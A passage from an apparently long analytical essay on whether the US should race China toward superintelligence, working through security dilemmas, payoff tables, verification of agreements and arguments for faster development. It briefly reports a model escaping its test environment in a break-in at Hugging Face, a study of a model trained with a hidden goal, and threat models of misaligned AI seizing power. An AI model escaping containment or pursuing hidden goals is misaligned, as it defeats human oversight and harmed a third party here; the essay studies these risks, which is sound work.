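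Aschenbrenner could also reply that he predicted what China would do once its leaders understood AGI, and did not claim that they were already racing. China's present restraint is compatible with that prediction, but so is almost any behaviour short of permanently renouncing AGI. A prediction that has not failed yet is a weak basis for a programme that could endanger everyone. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese leadership to take notice as AI began to automate software engineers' work and AI companies became enormously valuable. Both developments have occurred, and China is investing heavily, but more than two years after he wrote there is still no public sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

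His account of how China would compete also contains a tension. He wrote that Chinese models often relied on American designs, and that China's surest route to AGI was to steal American algorithms or finished systems. If so, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and an American slowdown would slow China too. American work likewise made the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme more urgent. A follower only months behind would not stop when the leader did, and China now has engineers who could continue on their own. But they would be slower without American work to copy, so an American slowdown would not simply mean that China built superintelligence by the date the United States would have.

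### The security dilemma

The two governments could end up racing even if each only wants to be safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. What one side does to protect itself makes the other less safe, so the other responds, and its response seems to confirm the first side's fears.

Washington sees restrictions on chips as a way to keep a dangerous technology from a dictatorship, but Beijing may see them as an attempt to keep China permanently weak, and a good reason to build its own chip industry. The American lead that Aschenbrenner wanted is even harder to interpret. He wanted it partly for safety, but a Chinese official reading his essay would learn that it could also disable China's nuclear weapons, and that America would offer China a deal only once it was clear that China had lost. The official could not tell whether the lead was meant for safety or conquest, because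 it would look the same either way until the last moment. Aschenbrenner expected the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous".

Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could provoke a Chinese effort that does not yet exist, and something like this may already be happening. When Chen Yixin called AI the main battleground, he warned that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order in China, and singled out the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model made for cybersecurity. The same weekend, Trump gave China as his reason for not slowing down. Each government could cite the other's position as proof that it had to hurry.

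The security dilemma assumes that both sides mainly want security, so it does not show that restraint is safe. If China's leaders want to dominate the world, American restraint would give them an opening. Aschenbrenner lists reasons to suspect them, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, the repression in Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. A government can behave this way at home and near its borders without planning to dominate the world, but policy should not depend on being certain that China won't try.

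Washington can still learn more about what China is doing. The Action Plan calls for more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, the sort of effort the Allies left until 1943. It also calls for regular comparisons of how far each country's military and intelligence services have adopted AI. Vivek Chilukuri, also of CNAS, commented in *Noteworthy* that America has no standing ability to compare its emerging technologies with its rivals', because the intelligence agencies look abroad while the Commerce Department looks at home. Filling this gap would cost little compared with a race, and the gap matters more as the technical lead shrinks.

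Some precautions also make both sides safer. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority. It lost nothing by doing so, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans. Rendall and colleagues propose that states likewise share methods for aligning AI, since no government gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. But while a lock does not make a warhead more powerful, a good method for controlling AI may also make it more useful, including to an army. A government might need AI to obey reliably before trusting it with weapons.

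## When is it rational to race toward something that could kill everyone?

Whether a government should race depends partly on what its rival will do, and the rival faces the same problem. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. Analysts give each outcome a payoff, a number that is higher the more a player wants that outcome, and then work out what each player would do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

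People who think countries cannot avoid a race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with these payoffs, where each cell lists A's payoff before B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose you are A. If B holds back, racing gets you 4 instead of 3. If B races, racing gets you 2 instead of 0. So racing is better for you whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so you both race and get 2 when you could have had 3. A mutual promise to hold back would not help, because each of you would gain by breaking it.

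Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race between two powers would be much more dangerous than this, so they cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. The race is now worse for both sides, but neither has a reason to act differently, because 1 is still better than the 0 for holding back alone. If the payoff fell below 0, each side would rather give way than race a determined rival. Game theorists call this chicken. It is hardly safer, because it rewards whichever side can convince the other that it will never stop.

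Escaping the prisoner's dilemma requires making racing less attractive when the other side holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the other side does. This is true only in a narrow sense, because racing is now as good as restraint against a rival who holds back and still better against one who races. A government with any doubt that its rival would hold back would therefore race.

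Their last change matters most. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because governments that cooperated could reduce the dangers together and would be less likely to go to war.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. A does best to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither side gains by breaking it, but a mutual race is stable too. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs means much, so the one in three threshold is not a real-world estimate.

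The increase from 3 to 5 is the weakest step, since it depends on governments using the time they gain to cooperate. A better reason to think the situation is a trust dilemma is that an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill the people who built it even if nobody was racing them. That danger lowers the payoff for racing alone as well as for a mutual race.

### How dangerous does the technology have to be?

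A forum essay from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works out how much danger it takes to change the game. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds it and keeps control gains *W*, and its rival loses the same amount. If the builder loses control, both sides suffer a disaster of size *D*. Let *h* be the chance of losing control. Racing alone is then better than mutual restraint only if

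(1 − *h*)·*W* > *h·D*

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the chance of disaster, *h*, rises above *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad the disaster is. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

The essay responds to Hunter Ash, who argues that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act. A country can deter a nuclear attack with weapons it never fires, but a country that has held back from building superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, his conclusion holds only for someone who thinks doom would be no worse than winning would be good. The harm from losing to the rival does not appear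 in the formula, so fear of losing can't turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

The worse losing would be, the more each side needs to trust the other before holding back. Suppose the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20 percent chance of happening. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is more than about 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be about 62 percent sure. Ash's worry about being left defenceless is therefore a good reason to demand strong evidence that the rival is holding back.

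The essay also assumes that disaster is equally likely whether one side builds or both do. But a country with no competitor could take its time. If that cut its risk from 20 percent to 3 percent in the example above, building alone would again be tempting, and mutual restraint would no longer be stable. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the two sides would be playing chicken, because letting the other side build slowly would be less bad than a hurried race. If losing is three times as bad, they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. So the essay's conclusion holds best if superintelligence is dangerous even when built slowly.

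Researchers at RAND reached a similar result by another route. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c* for the extra danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

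(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the slower country wins one time in five, the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. Mutual restraint is stable if the shared cost is larger than this gain. It may also be possible to calm a race without frightening anyone. If the winner could credibly promise to share the benefits of AI, *B* would rise and countries would gain less by hurrying.

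Even when the shared cost is high, each country in this model accelerates if it expects the other to, because the model assumes that the rival has already created the danger and a second country accelerating adds nothing to it. For the same reason, a shared catastrophe did not slow anyone down in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If the second country added more than 2.4 to the cost by accelerating, it would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

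They also study what happens when the countries can choose again each round until AGI arrives. In many repeated games, players cooperate because others can retaliate later if they don't. The arrival of AGI ends this game, so the threat of retaliation works only while the players expect a long future. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the countries can both keep going slowly as long as they earn more from ordinary AI that way than by both hurrying. When AGI seems close, the threat deters them less. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if governments make it early, though that is also when they are least likely to believe they need one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cooperation could become possible once a model of the race includes existential risks that build up over time.

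### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are enough to show that it is a bad idea. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman think these assumptions imply a serious danger of war, in addition to the dangers of losing control and of concentrating power at home.

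Their most original argument is about war. A rival that understood what superintelligence could do would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid an attack in three ways, but each has a problem. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no reason to race either. America might keep the project secret, but it would have to hide enormous construction sites and their use of electricity. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for America to spare time for safety.

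Spying creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the work, America will not keep its lead. If they can't, China has a stronger reason to attack.

A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, which would also make the builder more likely to lose control. Researchers would have very little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on a system so much more capable.

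Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" that overlaps with this list. A country that races may lose the race, start a war, or lose control of its AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but AI could make war more likely in new ways. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country falling behind might let machines decide when to launch its nuclear missiles, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Secret cyberattacks could also lead both sides to expect to win a confrontation, because one government might not know that its rival had already got into its systems.

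They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and arrange for safety afterwards. The plan assumes that America could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either frighten China into accepting its safety rules or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm.

Solving the alignment problem would not make winning the race safe either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, and alignment by itself would prevent only one of them, a seizure of power by misaligned AI. The AI's owners could still misuse it, or fear of it could start a preventive war. A series of shocks could also break down society, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lost control without any revolt.

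These are good reasons to think that a race would be terrible for everyone, including the winner. But a race is self-defeating only if the country that joins it ends up worse off than it would have been by staying out, and that depends on the rival. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose American leaders think that if the United States builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance it will lose control. They also think that if the United States doesn't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If they consider those outcomes equally bad, they will build it, because a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20 percent chance.

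Katzke and Futerman reply that both countries would be safer still if neither built it. Given the dangers they describe, they are right, and an agreement not to build it would be very valuable. But governments would still have to be able to make one and keep it.

The example also depends on treating domination by a rival as no better than extinction, even though conquered people may one day be free again. In Pearl Buck's account, when Arthur Compton considered the danger of igniting the atmosphere, he thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

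### Can anyone check an agreement?

Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty was that either side could easily break out of it and race ahead. Katzke and Futerman answer that this worry belongs to the prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants to cheat. In a trust dilemma, a country wants to hold back as long as its rival probably will, so checks need not be perfect. They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. Restraint is then the better choice if there is more than a one in nine chance that the rival is also holding back. But that threshold is low because of the payoffs they chose. In the forum essay's model, where a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is at least 44 percent.

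Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to prove that a country is complying may also see its military secrets. Countries accept inspections more readily when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the rest of the economy does not depend on it. Ordinary AI meets neither condition, since accountants and armies can use the same model.

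Katzke and Futerman think countries could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence. A superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and no hospital or factory would depend on a system that did not exist yet. A country could protect its secrets by keeping the computers that train its largest models separate from those its military uses. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could provide further checks.

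The case for monitoring the buildings is persuasive, but satellite images can't show what the computers inside are doing. If companies reach superintelligence, they will probably get there by improving the same models they sell to programmers and offices. An inspector would then have to examine valuable commercial systems closely to tell a permitted model from a forbidden one, and the conflict between openness and secrecy would return.

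The checks may also stop working after some years. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Katzke and Futerman admit that smaller training runs, or training spread across many sites, would make AI development harder to control. So an agreement that relies on watching large data centres would probably delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently. The delay would still be very valuable if people used it to learn how to control such systems.

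Governments could also make breakout harder by setting the limit well below superintelligence. A country that cheated would then need longer to get there, giving the others more time to notice and respond. Aschenbrenner's objection would be very strong if governments waited to agree on a limit until both sides were a few months from superintelligence.

An agreement not to race also needs someone to respond when a country cheats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for doing this beyond severe economic sanctions. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of such a conflict would be enough to enforce an agreement. This is a little too convenient, because they count the same conflict among the main dangers of a race. An agreement backed by that threat would be safer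 than a race mainly because countries would have fewer occasions to carry out the threat.

### Whose payoffs count?

The tables treat each country as one person, but a few leaders make the decision, and some of them might gain from a race that would harm most of their citizens. Katzke and Futerman count it as a drawback of winning that a handful of people would hold enormous power, but someone who expects to be among them may see that as a benefit.

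A reader's comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out another private motive. Superintelligence might cure ageing, so building it quickly could determine whether a particular leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The author replied that government officials don't yet think this way, although the heads of AI companies might. In the essay's formula, such a private prize makes *W* larger. A leader who valued winning as highly as he feared the disaster would prefer mutual restraint only if the chance of disaster were above 50 percent.

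Leaders would die in an extinction too, so their interests can't differ completely from everyone else's. A more serious problem may be that leaders don't believe in the danger. Anyone who thinks AI can't escape human control will see a prisoner's dilemma, even if the game is really a trust dilemma. If only one government sees the danger, it can't expect its rival to hold back, so it has a reason to race too. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries judge the risks and rewards the same way. They conclude that the United States and China would need to establish such a shared view, and ways to verify each other's actions, before they could cooperate.

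Katzke and Futerman's assumption that governments mainly want to survive is also questionable. The official American goal since 2025 has been dominance, and a government that wants dominance gains more from racing alone than their table shows.

A country that can't rely on its rival has options besides racing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens, for instance by making its AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI weapons. These preparations would be useful whether or not China raced, though they would protect better against a hostile army than against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

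### How much safety would racers give up?

Countries or companies that race can choose how much care to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models a race in which every team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of *n* teams has some skill at building AI, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

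Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. If every team has chosen the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by *μ*, and each extra win is worth *s·e*, because it replaces a rival's success with its own. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a greater risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, so that *s·e*/*μ* = 1/*n*. This gives

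*s* = *μ*/(*e·n*)

or complete safety if the result is more than 1. Teams take less care when there are more of them and when they dislike each other more. They take more care when skill matters more, because cutting corners then gains them less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know every team's skill. The table gives the results of their formulas when *μ* is 2.

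| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes every case in the table more dangerous, and reducing enmity never makes one worse. Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams lack information. When every team has full information, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead can give a developer room for safety, but it also shows that the leader needs a longer lead when the rivals are bitter enemies.

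There are exceptions. Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only unskilled teams gamble and an unskilled team rarely beats four others. Sharing information can also help when skill matters little and enmity is low. With *μ* and enmity both at 0.5, two teams that know each other's skill as well as their own run a 67 percent risk, compared with 78 percent if each knows only its own.

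The result about information counts against Kreps's hope that clearer knowledge of AI would calm rivals. It also makes inspections harder to design, because inspectors who reported that two countries were nearly level could make both hurry. Inspectors would need to show that nobody was breaking the agreement while revealing as little as possible about how advanced each side's AI was.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and shows what the racers lose. For two bitter enemies, each side's expected payoff is half the average level of safety. If they know everything about each other and *μ* is 2, each expects about 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. So even teams determined to build AI could gain from agreeing on how carefully to do it.

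Experiments with people give the model some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to their opponent's previous choice. Their willingness to take risks did not fully explain these patterns. Volunteers in a game have much less to lose than governments do, so the experiment is better evidence that competition tempts people to take risks than of how far a government would go.

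In the model, somebody always builds the AI and no team can refuse to take part, so it leaves out the most important choice, which is whether to race at all. To find out when a country should race, we have to compare racing with refraining.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. It ignores the benefits of the technology and counts extinction as a loss of 1.

If we refrain, the rival builds the technology with probability *q*. It then causes a catastrophe with probability *r*. If it avoids one, it dominates us, which is a loss of *d*. Refraining therefore costs

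*q*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*)

If we race, we win with probability *w* and cause a catastrophe with probability *b*, because we are in a hurry. If we lose, the rival has been hurrying as well, and its risk of catastrophe is *r′*. Racing costs

*wb* + (1 − *w*)(*r′* + (1 − *r′*)*d*)

| | Bomb-like case | AI-like case |
|---|---|---|
| Our risk of catastrophe if we race (*b*) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rival's risk if we race (*r′*) | 0 | 0.2 |
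| Rival's risk if we refrain (*r*) | 0 | 0.15 |
| Loss if the rival dominates (*d*) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Our chance of winning (*w*) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Cost of racing** | **0.10** | **0.296** |
| **Cost of refraining** | **0.5 × *q*** | **0.405 × *q*** |
| **Racing pays if *q* is above** | **0.2** | **about 0.73** |

In the bomb-like case, all the danger comes from whoever holds the weapon. Racing is rational if the rival has more than a one in five chance of building it. Frisch and Peierls reasoned roughly this way in 1940. The size of *d* doesn't affect this threshold. When the technology can't cause a catastrophe by itself, racing is rational whenever *q* is greater than our chance of losing the race.

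In the AI-like case, winning is dangerous too. Racing has an expected loss of 0.296, of which 0.12 comes from races that we win. Racing is rational only if the rival is at least 73 percent likely to build superintelligence when we don't. The loss of 0.3 assigned to domination by a dictatorship may be too low, but even if domination were as bad as extinction, the threshold would fall only to 52 percent, well above the threshold for the bomb.

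Now suppose the two countries agree not to build it, and the rival breaks the agreement with probability 0.3. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.405, or about 0.12, which is less than half the loss from racing. If the rival rushed to build it in secret, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the expected loss would rise only to about 0.13. An agreement can therefore be well worth having even if the rival is quite likely to break it.

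If the rival is certain to build, refraining has an expected loss of 0.405, and racing becomes the better of two bad choices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on this case because they think no real rival is certain to race whatever happens. The answer also depends on how much racing adds to the risk. In the example, racing raises each side's risk from 15 to 20 percent. If it raised the risk above about 32 percent, refraining would be the better choice even against a rival who was certain to build.

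Leaving out the benefits makes building look worse than it may be. Suppose a country believes it would gain more than a quarter as much from being the only one with a safe superintelligence as it would lose from extinction. It would then be tempted to build even if the risk of catastrophe were 20 percent and its rival held back. The two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement would need strong enforcement as well as good inspections.

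### When racing makes the rival race

So far *q* has been fixed, but in a security dilemma our decision to race can raise it. This is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the case for racing a possible self-fulfilling prophecy.

The calculation should use the chance that the rival will build superintelligence if we refrain. That chance is hard to estimate while we are racing, because the rival's behaviour is partly a response to ours, and it is easy to use the wrong number. Suppose our intelligence agencies report a 90 percent chance that the rival will build it. The expected loss from refraining would then be about 0.36, so racing, at 0.296, seems right. But the agencies may have assumed that we will race, and the chance might be only 50 percent if we held back. In that case, the expected loss from refraining would be about 0.20, and racing would be a mistake.

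Restraint could also prompt a rival that wants to dominate to speed up. The rival might see an opportunity, or suspect a trick, as Sakharov expected of Stalin. Present evidence suggests that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, so an American race could raise *q* more than it would if China were already going as fast as it could.

A race may also become harder to leave the longer it lasts. Suppose that *q* is 50 percent at the start, and we race even though we shouldn't. After some years, the rival has built data centres and trained engineers, and is 85 percent likely to continue even if we stop. Stopping alone now has an expected loss of about 0.34, compared with 0.296 for continuing. Our leaders could truthfully say that they had no better choice on their own than to continue, although they would have had one if their predecessors had never started. An agreement would still be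 better than racing on, as long as the chance that the rival broke it was below 73 percent.

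## Can building sooner make a dangerous technology safer?

Some arguments for building AI soon would apply even if there were only one developer. Their supporters think people could learn from early AI how to make later AI safe, or that early AI could prevent a sudden jump in ability or protect people from something worse.

### Learning from capable models

The learning argument is that safety researchers need the most capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two good reasons for it. Researchers will eventually have to align systems with superhuman abilities, and what they learn from weaker systems may not carry over. Capable systems can also do some of the research. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human and use it to align stronger systems.

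The Claude agents that beat two human researchers at a safety problem in April 2026 illustrate both reasons. Anthropic reports that the agents designed every experiment themselves, which weaker models could not have done. Their method then failed to transfer cleanly to full-size models, so a laboratory with only small models could have believed it had solved the problem. The break-in at Hugging Face that July also required capable models, because a weaker system could not have escaped the test environment. OpenAI learned from the break-in, but the incident harmed another company.

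Other findings did not require the strongest model available. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it, and three succeeded. The exercise worked because the organisers knew what the goal was.

Better models also do little to help with the non-technical parts of safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislatures need time to deliberate, and that no advance in machine learning will by itself produce an agreement between China and the United States. Developers in a race keep their methods secret, which makes public debate harder.

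### Half the time at every level

In their main reply, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that capable models help safety research. But if a developer doubles its pace, it replaces each model twice as soon, so researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of capability. They will therefore know less about safety when AI reaches any given level.

Let *r*(*c*) be the safety progress that researchers make each month with models of capability *c*, and let *v* be the number of levels developers climb each month. The total safety progress by level *C* is

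∫ *r*(*c*)/*v* d*c*, from the starting level to *C*

Doubling *v* halves this total, no matter how steeply *r* rises with capability. Because the learning argument is about *r*, it can't make the case for speed without a further claim about *v*.

A supporter could answer that a faster company earns more and can spend more on safety. But it would have to double its safety work at every level just to offset the added risk. OpenAI's record is discouraging. According to reporting that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, the company broke a promise to give its alignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, and it disbanded the team in 2024.

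The argument for speed is better if the deployment date is fixed. Suppose a developer will deploy AGI in six years, and researchers make one unit of safety progress a year with weak models and four with strong, nearly finished ones. Five years with weak models and one with strong models yield nine units, while three years with each yield fifteen. Hurrying through the early stages helps, but only if the developer then waits to deploy. If it reaches strong models after three years and deploys them six months later, it gets only five units.

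The developer must be able to stop at the end, when the product is most valuable. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and a developer gains little from learning that its model is unsafe if it can't hold the model back.

No one knows how much safer the extra time would make the technology. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and finish no more than a year late. In this scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take about 17 of the 30 months allowed if the laboratory put all its computing power into safety. The laboratory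 could then develop its models, and one version of this plan lowers the risk to 8 percent.

These figures are based on other people's guesses about AI risk. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

### Scarce computing power

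In his 2023 post for OpenAI, Sam Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI came soon or late and whether progress afterwards was slow or fast. He wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was soon and slow, partly because if AGI came soon, less unused computing power would be available for a sudden jump in its abilities.

This argument favours building AI before chips become plentiful, so it would be odd for someone who believed it to speed up chip production. But in February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip-making. OpenAI is also one of the companies behind Stargate, the data centre plan that Trump endorsed.

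Altman's defenders can partly answer the objection by arguing that the danger comes from unused chips, and that if companies put each new chip to work as it arrives, AI improves steadily without a sudden jump. But a company can switch chips from answering customers' questions to running an automated AI researcher, so expanding computing power makes a sudden jump easier even if every chip is busy. In Gan's scenario, 45 percent of the laboratory's computing power serves customers at the start, and a company that found a much better method could switch those chips to it.

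AI progress has also been fast since 2023. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months before. In March 2024, its best model could do software tasks that take a person four minutes. Two years later, its best model could do tasks that take twelve hours. Progress might have been even more sudden if the laboratories had waited, though nobody can test this. But early success also attracted investment that paid for more chips, so building sooner helped create the abundance of chips it was supposed to avoid.

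The overhang argument is stronger as an objection to a badly designed pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that if companies stop training AI while hardware and algorithms keep improving, progress could be explosive when the pause ends.

A pause could also cover chip production, or a rule could limit how developers use their chips after the pause. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. A laboratory that would have needed half its computing power to follow its original schedule needs only an eighth if it starts a year late, and it can spend most of the rest on safety. The extra chips make development safer only if the laboratory keeps to the old schedule when it could go much faster, and a race after the pause would give it a strong reason to speed up.

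### Defenders first

Scientific American reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly, saying the model was too good at finding flaws in software. The argument for building such a model early is that attackers would eventually have similar ones, so defenders need time to find and repair the flaws first. In the first weeks of an effort called Project Glasswing, the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the world's most important systems.

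The protection argument is most convincing here because the flaws already existed, and an attacker could have found some of them without AI. A repaired flaw also stays repaired, so a few months' lead can bring lasting safety.

But Anthropic adds that defenders now find vulnerabilities faster than they can patch them. A more powerful model would lengthen the list of known flaws without giving anyone more time to fix them, and anyone who stole the list could use it immediately. Defenders would now gain more from extra engineers, or from a longer wait before attackers got similar models. Developers who race shorten that wait, because their rivals learn from them and open-weight models follow some months behind.

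The defenders also need a model only slightly better than the attackers', so they don't need the fastest possible progress. A general race would improve the attackers' models as well as their own. As with gain-of-function research, preparing for a danger may bring it closer.

The argument for building sooner is different for dangers that AI did not create. If AI could prevent pandemics or help governments avoid nuclear war, delaying AI would leave the world exposed to those dangers for longer.

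### Risks that accumulate and risks of a transition

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a certain condition lasts. The chance of nuclear war is an example, because every year that rivals have nuclear weapons adds to it. A step risk comes from making a change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this a transition risk, a term others have adopted.

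Delay increases exposure to state risks, but it can reduce a transition risk if people use the time to prepare. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these effects on the assumption that a safe superintelligence would end all other existential risks. Humanity's chance of surviving is then highest if people keep waiting while another year of preparation would remove more risk than the year adds, and launch when the two are equal.

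Suppose that launching an advanced AI now carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, that this risk falls by a tenth each year, and that all other dangers together have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year. Waiting one year cuts the launch risk by one percentage point, ten times the risk it adds from other dangers. It would be worth waiting about 22 years, until the launch risk was just under 1 percent. If the other dangers were ten times as great, people should launch much sooner. People who want to hurry to save humanity therefore need to show that the present is very dangerous, or that waiting would do little to make AI safer.

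Binder also warns that developers who care mainly about their own survival would accept bigger risks than humanity should. Giving them better safety techniques might tempt them to launch sooner, so it may not always reduce the overall risk.

### When faster growth lowers total risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the case for outpacing China, also worked with the economist Philip Trammell on a more general argument for speed. Their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), begins with a world where all the danger is state risk and depends only on how advanced technology is.

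If δ(*A*) is the yearly risk at technology level *A*, and *v* is the speed at which technology advances, the total risk is

∫ δ(*A*)/*v* d*A*

The calculation is the same as for safety progress. Doubling the speed halves the time people spend at each level, which halves both what they learn there and their exposure to its dangers. Speed is good if the benefit of less exposure outweighs the loss of learning.

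In this first model, faster progress can reduce the risk of catastrophe but never increase it. If advanced technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe will come eventually at any speed. If it does become safe, people who advance faster reach safety sooner. Halting progress would eventually be fatal, because even a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. If people returned to the technology of 1924, they would have to live through the dangers of the past century again.

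Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that technology might become safer as people grow richer, because they value an extra purchase less and their lives more, and so will give up more income for safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls, but it falls quickly enough to make long-term survival possible only if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough. In their example, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run, and jumping ten years ahead raises this by about 0.7 percentage points.

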